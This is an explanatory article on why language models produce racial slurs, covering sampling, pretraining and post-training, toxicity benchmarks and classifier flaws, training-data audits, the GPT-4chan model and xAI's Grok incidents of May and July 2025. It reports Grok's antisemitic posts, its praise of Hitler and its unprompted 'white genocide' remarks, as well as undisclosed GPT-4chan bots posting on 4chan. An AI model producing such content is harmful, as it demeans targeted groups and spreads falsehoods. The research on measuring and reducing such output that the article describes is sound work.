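# Racial slurs from language models: their causes, their harms, and the argument over AI risk and benefit

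## What a language model is, what counts as a slur, and how such output is measured

A language model is a program trained to predict the next piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Grok write their answers by repeating that prediction. Some of those answers have contained racial slurs or other demeaning text about ethnic and religious groups, sometimes on request and sometimes not. Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016 and xAI's Grok in July 2025 are among the best-known public cases. The four main causes proposed are the text the models learned from, the developers' choices, the users, and a hateful character that a model may pick up in training. People also disagree about whether such an incident is a warning about AI or a minor fault not worth much effort to prevent.

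### How a language model produces text

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, based on the text so far. A token is a whole word or a fragment of one. The program draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Older programs did something similar by counting word sequences. A large language model instead learns its probabilities by guessing the next word, according to Vassar College's lecture slides *Large Language Models Part 1* (2025).

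The draw can follow several rules, which course slides from the University of Washington compare on the unfinished sentence "The city of Paris is". Always taking the likeliest word gives "the capital of France". Drawing from the whole range of words, however improbable, gives "accordion Tuesday gravel". Nucleus sampling is a compromise. It draws only from the likeliest words, up to a set share of the total probability such as 90%, and here it gives a remark about the city's architecture. A further setting, the temperature T, controls how evenly the probability is spread. If s(w) is the model's raw score for the word w, then

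P(w) = exp(s(w)/T) / Σ exp(s(w′)/T),

where the sum runs over all words w′. A low temperature favours the likeliest words and a high one gives rare words more of a chance.

Because of this randomness, the same message can produce a harmless answer many times and a slur once. A reader therefore can't tell from one screenshot how common such output is, or rule it out after one harmless answer. The preceding text affects the output at least as much as chance does. After a sentence about Paris, a slur is so improbable that nucleus sampling would normally exclude it, but after a page of racist forum posts, it may be one of the most likely words.

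The probabilities come from training, which has two main stages. In the first, pretraining, a program runs the model on a huge body of mostly human-written text. At each step it compares the model's prediction with the word that actually came next, then adjusts the model to make that word more probable. In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) attribute models' knowledge of language and the world to pretraining. The result is a base model, which continues any text it receives with similar content and style and has no particular tendency to be helpful or polite.

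Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as refining a model for specific tasks after the main training. Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, outline two methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's outputs, and further training moves the model towards what they prefer. In Constitutional AI, developers write a set of rules, the model critiques and revises its own answers by those rules, and AI feedback replaces much of the human judging. Developers use such methods partly to make a model refuse hateful requests. The methods change how likely a slur is in a given situation but leave the word in the model's vocabulary.

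Developers can also change a model's behavior without further training by editing the system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the user's message and usually hidden from the user. The model processes these instructions as part of the preceding text, so changing a few lines can alter the tone of every conversation that follows.

### What counts as a slur

A slur is a word that demeans people for belonging to a group, such as a race or religion. The term covers only particular words, so it is narrower than what people usually mean by racist output.

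Text can contain a slur without using it as an insult. Philosophers distinguish using a word from mentioning it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with the word "bananas", which is used in "Bananas have a peel" and mentioned in a remark that "Bananas" has seven letters. Someone who hurls a slur at a stranger uses it, while a dictionary entry, a court record or a chatbot explaining the slur's origin to a student mentions it. Much counterspeech, meaning replies that quote a hateful claim to rebut it, also mentions slurs. Members of a group may also reclaim a slur once aimed at them, using it among themselves as an expression of empowerment. Because the same word can appear in all these cases, a list of forbidden words cannot distinguish them.

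Text can also be racist without containing a slur. A stereotype attributes a trait to a whole group, and it can be phrased politely. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "implicit hate speech" for text that demeans a group through stereotypes, sarcasm, humour or metaphor. One of its examples ties a person's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin, without using a slur or naming a group.

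A biased decision is also different, since it may involve no offensive text. A model that helps to sort job applications could mark down applicants from one group while writing courteously about everyone, and researchers have found such covert prejudice against speakers of African American English. Conversely, a model that prints slurs on request might sort the applications fairly, so how often a model produces slurs is a poor guide to how it treats people in other respects.

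### Unasked, requested and extracted slurs

Public argument often runs together three events that have little in common beyond the word on the screen.

An unasked slur appears in reply to an ordinary message, such as a request for a recipe or a summary. Since the user did nothing to prompt it, the cause must lie in the model, its training or its instructions. A requested slur follows a direct request, such as one for a racist joke. The model may have complied because the developer failed to train a refusal or decided against one. An extracted slur appears only after the user has worked around the model's refusals, which is known as jailbreaking. It is evidence that someone who tries can get past the refusals, but little evidence of what other users will see. Unasked and requested slurs together make up free generation, in which the model does not refuse.

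The boundaries are not always sharp. A user may paste in hateful text without asking for anything in particular, or ask for a novel in which a bigot speaks. A reader who sees a screenshot of only the answer cannot tell which kind of event took place. This is one reason researchers prefer tests in which they control the prompt, the text that the model receives.

### RealToxicityPrompts

The most influential of these tests, *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), predates the era of chatbots. It measured how often a model produced abusive text when continuing ordinary text from the web. The researchers took sentences from a large collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and scored each with Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Its toxicity score, from 0 to 1, estimates how likely readers are to find a text rude or hateful.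 Toxic sentences are rare, so the researchers oversampled them by taking 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the scale. They cut every sentence in half and used the first half as a prompt. After cleaning, about 99,000 prompts remained, averaging about twelve tokens each. Some 77,000 of them scored below 0.5 and counted as non-toxic.

Each model then generated 25 continuations of each prompt, each up to 20 tokens long, with nucleus sampling set at 90%. Perspective scored the continuations, and the researchers reported two figures. The expected maximum toxicity is the highest of a prompt's 25 scores, averaged over all prompts. The toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scored 0.5 or more.

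| Model | Non-toxic prompts: expected maximum | Non-toxic prompts: at least one toxic sample | Toxic prompts: expected maximum | Toxic prompts: at least one toxic sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0.58 | 60% | 0.78 | 90% |
| GPT-2 | 0.51 | 48% | 0.75 | 88% |
| GPT-3 | 0.52 | 50% | 0.75 | 87% |
| CTRL | 0.52 | 50% | 0.73 | 85% |
| CTRL, Wikipedia setting | 0.49 | 44% | 0.71 | 82% |

So for roughly half of the harmless openings, 25 attempts were enough to produce something that Perspective rated toxic. Even without a prompt, all five models had an expected maximum above 0.5 within 100 attempts. These results are dated, since all five were base models from 2020 or earlier, without the post-training that later assistants received. The 48% for GPT-2 is the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation in 25, not the share of its output that was toxic. "Toxic" also covered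 every sort of rudeness, from swearing to threats, so the figure does not measure how often the model produced a racial slur.

The choice of 25 samples matters a good deal when the event is rare. Here is an illustrative example, with invented numbers. Suppose that a chatbot produces a slur once in every 10,000 responses, independently of the prompt. The chance that 25 samples contain at least one is

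1 − (1 − 0.0001)²⁵ ≈ 0.0025,

or about 0.25%. In a table like the one above, this would round to 0%. Yet if the chatbot gives ten million responses, about 1,000 of them will contain a slur. A tester who wanted a 95% chance of seeing even one would need about 30,000 samples. A low score on such a test is therefore compatible with a steady supply of incidents, and a steady supply of incidents is compatible with a very low rate.

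Newer studies have reused the method, though seldom in the same form. Surana and colleagues ran GPT-2 again on a subset of the prompts, with one continuation for each, and found that 4.2% scored above 0.5. The earlier figure for the same model was 48%, and most of the difference probably arises because that test allowed 25 attempts per prompt. If every attempt carried an independent 4.2% risk, 25 attempts would produce at least one toxic text for about 66% of prompts. The share would be lower if the risk were concentrated in certain prompts.

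In *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026) compared base models with post-trained versions of the same models, using prompts from another test suite, DecodingTrust. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts was 20.3% for the base model and 2.6% for the post-trained one. On toxic prompts, it was 98.8% for the base model and 62.8% for the post-trained one. For Mistral 7B, it fell from 21.7% to 4.7% on non-toxic prompts and from 99.5% to 79.3% on toxic ones. Zhang and colleagues describe toxicity probability as an average score, but this cannot be right because it exceeds the expected maximum they report for the same toxic prompts. Their figures are therefore safer to compare with each other than with those of 2020. They do support the conclusion that post-training reduced toxicity by a larger proportion on harmless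 prompts than on abusive ones. All the models were small and had open weights, so the rates do not carry over to the large commercial assistants of 2026.

### What toxicity scores get wrong

These measurements depend on the scorer's accuracy. Gehman and colleagues judged 100 GPT-2 texts themselves and agreed with Perspective on 80% of them, compared with 88% for texts from the web. They warned that Perspective relied on individual words and could miss subtler bias.

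*ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) made this weakness hard to ignore. GPT-3 wrote the dataset's 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, about half of them hateful and half harmless. By design, 98.2% contain no slur or swearword. For a subset, the researchers paired GPT-3 with a toxicity classifier to produce statements that the classifier would misjudge. Existing classifiers missed some hateful statements and flagged some harmless ones. They passed a claim that a group had been bred for sport and entertainment, and they flagged a sentence that called child abuse, racism and sexism wrong. This is partly because online text about minorities is so often abusive that a classifier can learn to treat a group's name as a sign of toxicity.

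Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues audited five commercial classifiers in 2024. On a balanced sample of ToxiGen statements, Perspective missed 75.4% of the hateful ones and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the harmless ones. Google's moderation tool missed only 35.5% but wrongly flagged 39.1%. Given 200 hateful and 200 harmless statements about Jewish people, it labelled 385 of the 400 as toxic. ToxiGen is machine-written and meant to be difficult, so these are not error rates for everyday text. Perspective missed 20.9% on a set of longer, more openly abusive comments by human writers, but 55% on human-written implicit hate. Some of its errors come from where the cut-off is set, because its scores separate hateful from harmless statements much better than its yes-or-no verdicts suggest. It ranked a random hateful ToxiGen statement above a random harmless one 82.9% of the time.

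A model trained to avoid rude words could therefore get an excellent toxicity score and still produce politely worded racism. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) suggests how much toxic output might remain after post-training. It tested four small post-trained models, three from Meta's Llama family and one from Alibaba's Qwen family, on ToxiGen prompts and rated 34% to 40% of their responses as toxic. The prompts were a stress test, so ordinary users would see far less.

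Mentions cause the opposite kind of error. Gligorić and colleagues tested classifiers on counterspeech written by human experts. Perspective, judged by its toxicity score, wrongly marked 20% of it as hateful, while GPT-4, a much more capable model, wrongly marked 8.9%. But when they asked GPT-4 directly whether hateful language was being used or mentioned, it misclassified 20% of the mentions as uses. Explaining the distinction in the prompt reduced the errors.

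Researchers also disagree about what a Perspective score means. Gehman and colleagues read it as a probability of toxicity. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) review 241 papers that use or study the service. They object that Jigsaw normalised the scores on an artificial dataset that was half toxic, so a score of 0.7 corresponds to no particular severity or level of agreement among readers. Perspective also scores only the first 501 characters of a text, so a slur at the end of a long chatbot answer would not affect the result. Its scores are uneven across languages too. One abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

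Perspective's scoring has also changed over time, because Jigsaw retrained it periodically, often without notice. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the unchanged RealToxicityPrompts sentences in February 2023, and the number of prompts rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. They also rescored the outputs of 37 models on a public leaderboard, and one OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd. A decline in published toxicity scores between 2020 and 2023 may therefore reflect lower scores for the same text as well as better models. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day, after which nobody will be able to repeat the check.

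## The view that training text is the cause

Many researchers trace slurs to the text that models learn from. People have posted slurs on the web for decades, and models trained to reproduce the patterns in that writing produce slurs too. *Your favorite A.I. language tool is toxic* (Vanian, 2020) quotes Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, as saying that anyone who gathers enough sentences without care is "holding a mirror to the frankly varied ugly sides of human nature". On this view, a model that produces a slur is doing what its developers trained it to do rather than malfunctioning.

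### Resnik's argument

Resnik (2024) makes the most careful case for this view in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, a position paper that *Computational Linguistics* accepted in 2025. He argues that harmful bias is inevitable in any large language model of the current design. By bias he means a leaning that a system has before it receives the details of a case. Bias is harmful when it rests on information that people ought not to use, such as a person's race or sex.

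The argument starts from what training rewards. Treat human language as a probability distribution P over sequences of words, and the model as a second distribution M that should match it. The standard measure of the gap between them is the relative entropy,

D(P‖M) = Σ P(w) log [P(w) / M(w)],

where the sum runs over all sequences w. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Nobody knows P itself, so pretraining uses a huge sample of human writing in its place.

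The formula includes no reward for avoiding slurs. If writers follow a certain passage with a slur once in 1,000 times, the model scores best when it also gives the slur a probability of 1 in 1,000. A lower probability widens the gap between the model and the text, and a probability of zero makes the gap infinite.

Resnik then argues that people's knowledge and attitudes shape what they write, so a model that predicts their writing well will pick up much of that knowledge and many of those attitudes. This is how models learn grammar and a rough sense of how objects behave. But "a lot of what's in people's heads sucks", as he puts it, and models pick up racial stereotypes and extreme nationalism in the same way.

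Resnik concludes that harmful bias is built into language models, and is not a bug that can be fixed, because training does not separate the good structure in text from the bad. Resnik compares three statements that are statistically true in the United States today: a nurse is a healthcare worker, a nurse is likely to wear blue at work, and a nurse is likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion. The first is part of what the word means. The second merely happens to be true, and nobody objects if a person or a program relies on it. The third also happens to be true, but most people would consider it wrong for a party guest to assume that a woman in a dress is more likely to be a nurse than a man in a suit. In training, all three are facts about which words occur together. "Nurse" often appears near "hospital" because of its meaning and near "she" because of who has held the job, and the training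 goal rewards the model equally for learning either pattern.

He also doubts that post-training can solve the problem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the raters decide what is offensive, while the developers choose the raters and write their instructions. So the method replaces the biases of an enormous number of writers with those of a much smaller group. Norms can also change faster than companies release models. A further difficulty lies in the quantity that the training maximises, which is roughly

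average rating − β × (distance from the original model),

where β sets the weight of the second term. Without that term, a model can drift into gibberish that happens to earn high ratings. With it, the model stays close to the version that learned from human text, prejudice included. And nobody can see clearly what the adjustment has changed inside. Resnik cites research in which models praised African Americans when asked about them directly but still showed prejudice against their dialect. He likens the whole effort to squeezing a balloon, which bulges somewhere else. He would prefer a new design that separates a word's settled meaning from the company it keeps, though he does not propose a specific system.

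### What audits of the training text found

Several teams have checked how much hateful writing the training text contains. GPT-2 was trained on about eight million web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Gehman and colleagues scored this collection with Perspective and found that 4.3% of the documents scored 0.5 or more for toxicity. OpenAI had already excluded some offensive subreddits (Reddit's topic forums) and filtered the collection using a list of bad words.

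The same researchers traced where some of the pages came from, but could do so only for the roughly 2.3 million documents that also appeared in an open copy of the collection. Users had shared at least 63,000 of these on subreddits that Reddit had banned or quarantined (restricted access to). At least 40,000 came through the quarantined r/The_Donald and 4,000 through the banned r/WhiteRights. These are minimum figures for GPT-2's data. They count linked pages, not forum comments, so they include ordinary news articles shared on r/The_Donald. Still, pages shared on banned or quarantined subreddits were substantially more toxic than those shared on other subreddits.

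Larger models draw on Common Crawl, a regularly updated copy of much of the web, and estimates of how much hate speech it contains vary widely. *What's in the Box?* (Luccioni and Viviano, 2021) ran three hate-speech detectors on 5.8 million pages, and these flagged 4.0%, 5.2% and 6.4% of them. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) examined three million pages from Common Crawl and two filtered collections, C4 and FineWeb, and found toxic hate and violence in only 0.2% to 0.3%.

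Much of the difference comes from what each team counted. Mendu and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge whether a page promoted hatred or only discussed it, and they classed a further 1.2% to 3.5% of pages as only discussing it. One of Luccioni and Viviano's detectors flagged any page with three or more terms from a list, regardless of how the page used them. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) shows how much the method can matter even within one collection. A word list marked 0.01% of C4 as toxic, while a classifier that looked for any toxic sentence marked 5.75%. C4's builders had already removed pages by word list, so the first figure mostly shows that their filter worked.

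There is therefore no single correct percentage, but even the lowest estimate, 0.2%, amounts to two million pages in every billion. Common filters were also designed mainly to remove other material. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) reports that the builders of FineWeb and of Llama 3's training data excluded pages whose addresses were on blacklists, which catches pornography better than it catches racism. Another common filter ranks pages by how closely they resemble Wikipedia or a similar source. Luccioni and Viviano found that this filter removed little hate speech. One of their detectors flagged 5.8% of the highest-ranked third of pages and 5.7% of the lowest.

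*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) describes a language model as a program that stitches together pieces of language without reference to meaning. It argues that the web text used for training over-represents white supremacist and misogynistic views relative to their share among the public. In a 2016 survey, 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Harassment drives some people off the large sites, and filtering then removes more of their writing. The builders of the C4 dataset discarded every page that contained any of about 400 words. Most of the words were sexual and a handful were racial slurs, so the filter also removed pages on which gay people wrote about themselves and pages that reclaimed a slur.

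Later work supports the point about filters. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) examined twelve open collections of training text and found that African American Language made up as little as 0.007% of documents. Most of the automatic filters it tested were more likely to keep texts in White Mainstream English than texts in African American Language. The claim that racist opinions are over-represented has weaker support, because a survey of who uses a website does not measure what those users believe.

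### How context raises the odds

A model can write like hateful pages even if they make up under 1% of its training text, because the text it is continuing can make a rare source much more relevant. An example with invented numbers shows how strong this effect can be.

Suppose that hateful forums supply 1% of the training text and that a slur fills 5% of the next-word slots there. In all other text, it fills 0.001%. With no context, the chance that the next word is the slur is

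0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.0005,

or about 0.05%. Now give the model a passage that is 50 times likelier to come from such a forum than from anywhere else. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it does come from one rises from 1% to

(0.01 × 50) / (0.01 × 50 + 0.99) ≈ 0.34,

and the slur's probability becomes

0.34 × 0.05 + 0.66 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.017,

or about 1.7%. This is 33 times the starting figure, although nothing in the model has changed. The effect also works in reverse. After a passage that is 50 times *less* likely to come from a hateful forum, perhaps a recipe, the probability is about 0.002%. These are chances per word. If they stayed constant through a reply of 100 words, the slur would turn up in about 82% of replies to the hostile passage and 0.2% of replies to the recipe.

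Real models show the same pattern. Mendu and colleagues gave six small base models the openings of passages from web pages and had each model write up to 200 more tokens. When the opening was harmless, about 1% of the results counted as toxic hate or violence. The share was 7% for a middle category that included neutral discussion of such subjects, and 65% when the opening was itself toxic. The 65% figure is probably too high as a measure of what the models added, because the classifier judged the opening and the continuation together. The increase from 1% to 7% does not have this problem.

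A label in front of the text can have a similar effect. CTRL, one of the models that Gehman and colleagues tested, accepts a tag that specifies the kind of source to imitate. With the Wikipedia tag and no other prompt, its output was clearly less toxic than that of the other models. Most of this advantage disappeared when half a sentence from the web followed the tag. The calculation would predict this, since the half-sentence is further evidence about the source and can outweigh the tag.

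### GPT-4chan

In 2022 the AI researcher and YouTuber Yannic Kilcher got a very different model from GPT-J, a freely available language model, by training it further on posts from /pol/, the "politically incorrect" board of the anonymous forum 4chan. Mellor (2022), in *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’*, reports that Kilcher used 134.5 million posts written over three and a half years. The posts came from a dataset described in *Raiders of the Lost Kek* (2020), which found that 37% of them scored above 0.5 for toxicity on Perspective. The figure for GPT-2's training documents was 4.3%.

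Kilcher called the result, GPT-4chan, good "in a terrible sense" because it captured the board's offensiveness and nihilism well. He then let bots running the model post on /pol/ without disclosing that they were bots. Ten bots wrote about 30,000 posts in two 24-hour periods, roughly a tenth of all posts on the board, and many users thought they were people. An AI researcher quoted by Mellor said that when someone gave the model a harmless tweet, it responded with a racial slur.

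Critics objected that Kilcher had experimented on people without their consent. He replied that nobody could name a concrete instance of harm. The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, answered that a lack of documented harm within days of the release proved little. By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, and Hugging Face, the site that hosted it, had disabled access.

GPT-4chan kept GPT-J's design and started from its trained weights, so the new text is the obvious explanation for the change in its output. However, the evidence consists of demonstrations and anecdotes rather than slur counts for both models on the same prompts. All of the later training text came from /pol/, whereas pages promoting hatred are a small fraction of a normal web collection. GPT-4chan therefore shows that concentrated hateful text is enough to produce a model that uses slurs freely, but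 it is much weaker evidence about the effect of small amounts of such text in ordinary data. Experiments that filter or add hateful text in measured amounts would better test that effect.

### Slurs are easier to single out than other bias

Resnik writes about bias in general, and slurs are an awkward example of it. His nurse example works because no list of words could separate the acceptable associations from the unacceptable one. Slurs are a small set of words that people can list, so a developer can block them without solving the general problem.

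Gehman and colleagues blocked a list of slurs and profanities in GPT-2 by setting the probability of each word to zero. The share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell only from 48% to 43% for harmless prompts and from 88% to 81% for toxic ones. A defender of Resnik can point out that most of the abuse survived in other words, but a critic can reply that the listed slurs were gone, apart from misspellings and other variants, and that slurs were what needed explaining. Blocking also prevents the model from quoting a slur in a history lesson.

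Bender and colleagues answer the critic by placing slurs at one end of a continuum that runs through loaded terms for immigrants to phrases that treat a woman doctor as an exception. Removing the slurs leaves the rest of the continuum in place. This is a good reason not to treat a model without slurs as unprejudiced, but by arguing this way they also concede that the slurs can be removed separately.

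Human text also marks slurs as taboo, unlike the link between "nurse" and "she". Dictionaries label slurs offensive, newspapers replace their letters with asterisks, and forum users rebuke the people who post them. A model can learn the taboo from these examples. Mendu and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4o, to separate pages that promote hatred from pages that discuss it. On hate and violence, human experts agreed with 73% of its toxic labels, and it found 61% of the pages the experts considered toxic. GPT-4o made many errors, but these results are hard to explain if such models have no basis for the distinction.

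Resnik considers a similar objection at the end of his paper. He grants that he has no proof that models fail to learn the relevant distinctions. But he asks critics for a convincing counter-argument or for evidence beyond a model's answers to questions, since a model can answer well and still have the bias in its internal representations. This demand is reasonable for hidden prejudice but less reasonable for slurs, which appear in the model's output, though an untested prompt might still produce one. A model that has learned that a slur is taboo may also still output it, because pretraining rewards the model for predicting text by people who break the taboo as well as by those who keep it.

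He also responds in the same place to the objection that people are biased too. He replies that society has long experience of countering human prejudice but little idea what to expect from a model, and that engineers can change a model's design. He says a less biased design would "quite possibly" be less useful, at least for a while. He accepts that his conclusion depends on how companies now build models, which is to train one general-purpose system on a vast and largely unselected sample of human writing. His argument might not apply to a model trained on carefully chosen text.

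### Similar text, different rates

If training text alone determined how often models produce slurs, models trained on similar text should produce them at similar rates. Researchers find roughly this pattern in base models. The five models in the RealToxicityPrompts table had broadly similar scores, and for 1,225 of the prompts, every model produced at least one continuation scoring 0.9 or more. Mendu and colleagues also report fairly consistent rates across their six base models.

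The similarity does not hold after post-training. The post-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B produced toxic text on far fewer harmless prompts than its base model, although both were pretrained on the same text. *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (2024) extended the comparison to two versions of the post-trained model that outside developers had adapted. The one adapted for German produced fewer toxic outputs than the model it started from, while the one adapted for Chinese produced more.

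Comparisons between companies support the same conclusion, though less clearly. In *HALF* (2025), average toxicity scores on one set of prompts were all very low, ranging from 0.0010 for Anthropic's Claude 4 to 0.0023 for a small Llama model with three billion parameters. That model and another small Llama model scored disproportionately high on certain subjects, including Islam. Companies rarely publish their training text, so differences in the text could account for part of the gap, which is not possible when two models share the same pretraining.

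A defender can reply that the argument is meant to explain why a model can produce a slur at all and why a hostile passage makes one more likely, not how often models produce slurs. The evidence supports the argument on both points, but the argument does not explain why one company's chatbot prints slurs in answer to ordinary questions while a rival's refuses to.

Another possible reply is that fine-tuning examples are training text too, so the German and Chinese versions may differ because of their training text. The study could not test this, because the outside developers had not fully disclosed their data or methods. Even if the reply is right, it changes the view considerably, because a developer selects fine-tuning examples for a purpose, whereas people wrote the web without any model in mind. A slur that results from those examples is therefore at least partly the developer's doing.

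## The view that developers' instructions and tuning are the cause

People who blame developers point out that all the large chatbots start from models trained on a web that contains racist text, yet very few have praised Hitler in public. After pretraining, a company decides which answers to reward, what to put in the system prompt, which live sources to feed the model and how much to test before release. On this view, those decisions explain why one product turns hateful while its rivals do not. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) quotes Jeremy Blackburn, a computing professor, as saying that all models are "'aligned' to some set of ideals or preferences". It also quotes Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, as saying that "a single sentence can fundamentally change the way these systems respond".

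Both were talking about Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Anyone on Musk's social network X can tag Grok in a post and get a public reply in the same thread.

### Grok in July 2025

In June 2025 Musk complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media". He asked X users for politically incorrect but true statements to use in training. Czopek found that many of the replies were false, including a claim that COVID-19 vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths.

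On Friday, July 4, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". According to The Verge's report *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'*, xAI added several lines to Grok's public system prompt at 7:01 pm Eastern time that Sunday. They included instructions to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided that Grok had good evidence for them. The Verge added that xAI might also have made changes it did not publish. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* that users were complaining of a renewed political slant by Tuesday morning.

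Far worse posts appeared that day, July 8. A troll account with a Jewish surname had called children who died in the Texas floods "future fascists". Grok responded by linking Jewish surnames to "anti-white" activism and using a catchphrase from an antisemitic meme. It also called itself "MechaHitler", after a video-game villain. When a user asked which 20th-century figure could best deal with the problem, Grok named Hitler. When another asked why Hitler would be effective, it described rounding people up, taking away their rights and sending them to camps. Most of the posts that Czopek describes contain no slur in the narrow sense, but they demean Jews just as plainly.

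At about 6 pm Eastern, the Grok account called the posts an error by "an earlier model iteration". An hour later it announced that xAI was removing them and had acted to block hate speech before Grok posted it. xAI stopped Grok's text replies that evening. It deleted the line about political incorrectness late the same day, according to Ars Technica's report *Grok praises Hitler, gives credit to Musk for removing "woke filters"*. On July 9 xAI replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4, in a release planned before the incident.

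xAI apologised on July 12 for what it called "horrific behavior". Its statement, which the Dutch web page *Groks instructies* reproduces, blamed an update to "a code path upstream of the @grok bot", meaning software that prepares the input before it reaches the model. The company described this software as "independent of the underlying language model". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* gives the timing: the update went live at about 11 pm Pacific time on July 7 and ran for 16 hours. It brought back old instructions that xAI had meant to retire. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and another told it to match the tone, context and language of users' posts. xAI attributed their return to an "unintended action", according to Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist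 antisemitic posts*.

xAI said that these instructions had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones. This is plausible, since a hostile thread already makes hostile text more likely, and an instruction to match the thread's tone adds to the effect.

Musk gave three explanations of his own. On July 9 he wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please". PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was manipulated into praising Hitler* reports that he also blamed a "system prompt regression" that had let people manipulate Grok. On the day of the apology, he wrote that he had tried for hours to fix the problem through the system prompt, and he blamed "too much garbage" in the foundation model. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* reproduces the post, in which he also promised a better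 foundation model. A foundation model is roughly what earlier sections call a base model, so this complaint is close to Resnik's position. MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* cites his complaint in arguing that developers cannot fix the underlying causes of such faults.

The explanations are compatible. Grok could have learned hateful language from its training text, the restored instructions could have made it more likely to use that language, and users could then have prompted it to do so. But the explanations imply different remedies. If the instructions were the cause, deleting them should be enough, whereas a fault in the base model would require new training.

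xAI had a commercial reason to prefer the narrower explanation. On July 14, two days after the apology, it announced a contract worth up to $200 million with the US Department of Defense, as Mathews (2025), in *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*, reported. Another federal customer had already backed away. The General Services Administration, which manages government technology contracts, had been close to a large deal with xAI but dropped it after the posts, according to The Independent's *Trump officials wanted to give Musk's xAI a huge contract*, which cites reporting by Wired. The agency avoided calling this a ban. A spokesperson told FedScoop that a model's absence from its offerings was not "exclusion or a final determination", though FedScoop also found that a reseller had removed xAI's federal listing from its website. A later agreement did make Grok available to federal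 agencies. None of this shows that xAI's account was false, but it is a reason to look for evidence from outside the company.

### What changed and what stayed fixed

The episode resembles a natural experiment, in which events rather than researchers change only one factor. If xAI is right, the model stayed the same from July 7 to July 8 while its instructions changed. The hateful posts appeared after the old instructions returned and stopped when xAI took Grok's replies offline.

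The timing fits this account better than the popular one, in which the published line about political incorrectness was the cause. The upstream update went live at 2 am Eastern on July 8, 16 hours before the Grok account disowned the posts at 6 pm. The published line had already been online for 31 hours when the update went live. If that line was enough to make Grok praise Hitler, and if xAI put it into use on publication, such posts should have begun on Sunday night, but the ones that Czopek describes date from Tuesday. This evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive, because reporters collected striking examples and did not count hateful replies hour by hour.

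However, other things could have changed besides the instructions. Musk never explained what the "improvement" of July 4 was, and it might have included further training, perhaps on the material he had requested in June. Once the first posts had spread, many people also came to Grok to provoke more. It is just as hard to tell what stopped the posts, because within about a day xAI deleted a published line, paused replies, announced a block on hate speech and replaced the model, any one of which could have been enough.

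Outsiders cannot reconstruct the instructions either. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, the software developer Simon Willison compared xAI's explanation with its published prompts and found that the line about not being afraid to offend people appears nowhere in the prompts' history. The published prompts were therefore an incomplete record of what Grok received. Outsiders also cannot confirm that the model itself stayed the same.

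Much of the output is also missing. For *@GrokSet*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected about 1.1 million posts from 182,707 threads involving Grok between March and early October 2025. An automatic classifier flagged 366 of Grok's replies as toxic, or 0.09%, most of them obscene or insulting. It flagged none as identity attacks, even though the period includes July 8. Migliarini and colleagues warn that X may have deleted the worst posts before collection, so their rate is a lower bound. The classifier may also have missed hateful posts without swearwords, and the collection was only a sample. The dataset suggests that toxic replies were rare in ordinary use, but it cannot show what happened during those 16 hours.

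### Earlier and later changes to the instructions

Grok's behaviour in May 2025 is better evidence that an instruction can cause racially charged output. For several hours around May 14, Grok answered questions about baseball, animals and taxes with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. The phrase refers to a false claim that the country has organised the killing of white farmers. Training text alone is a poor explanation, since people rarely bring up South African farm murders when discussing baseball, and the users had not raised the subject. On May 15 xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt that told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

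The instruction apparently forced the subject into unrelated conversations without making Grok endorse the claim every time. In the reply about baseball, Grok called the claim "highly debated" and added that South African courts had described it as imagined. It is hard to be more precise because xAI never published the altered prompt, as *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) notes.

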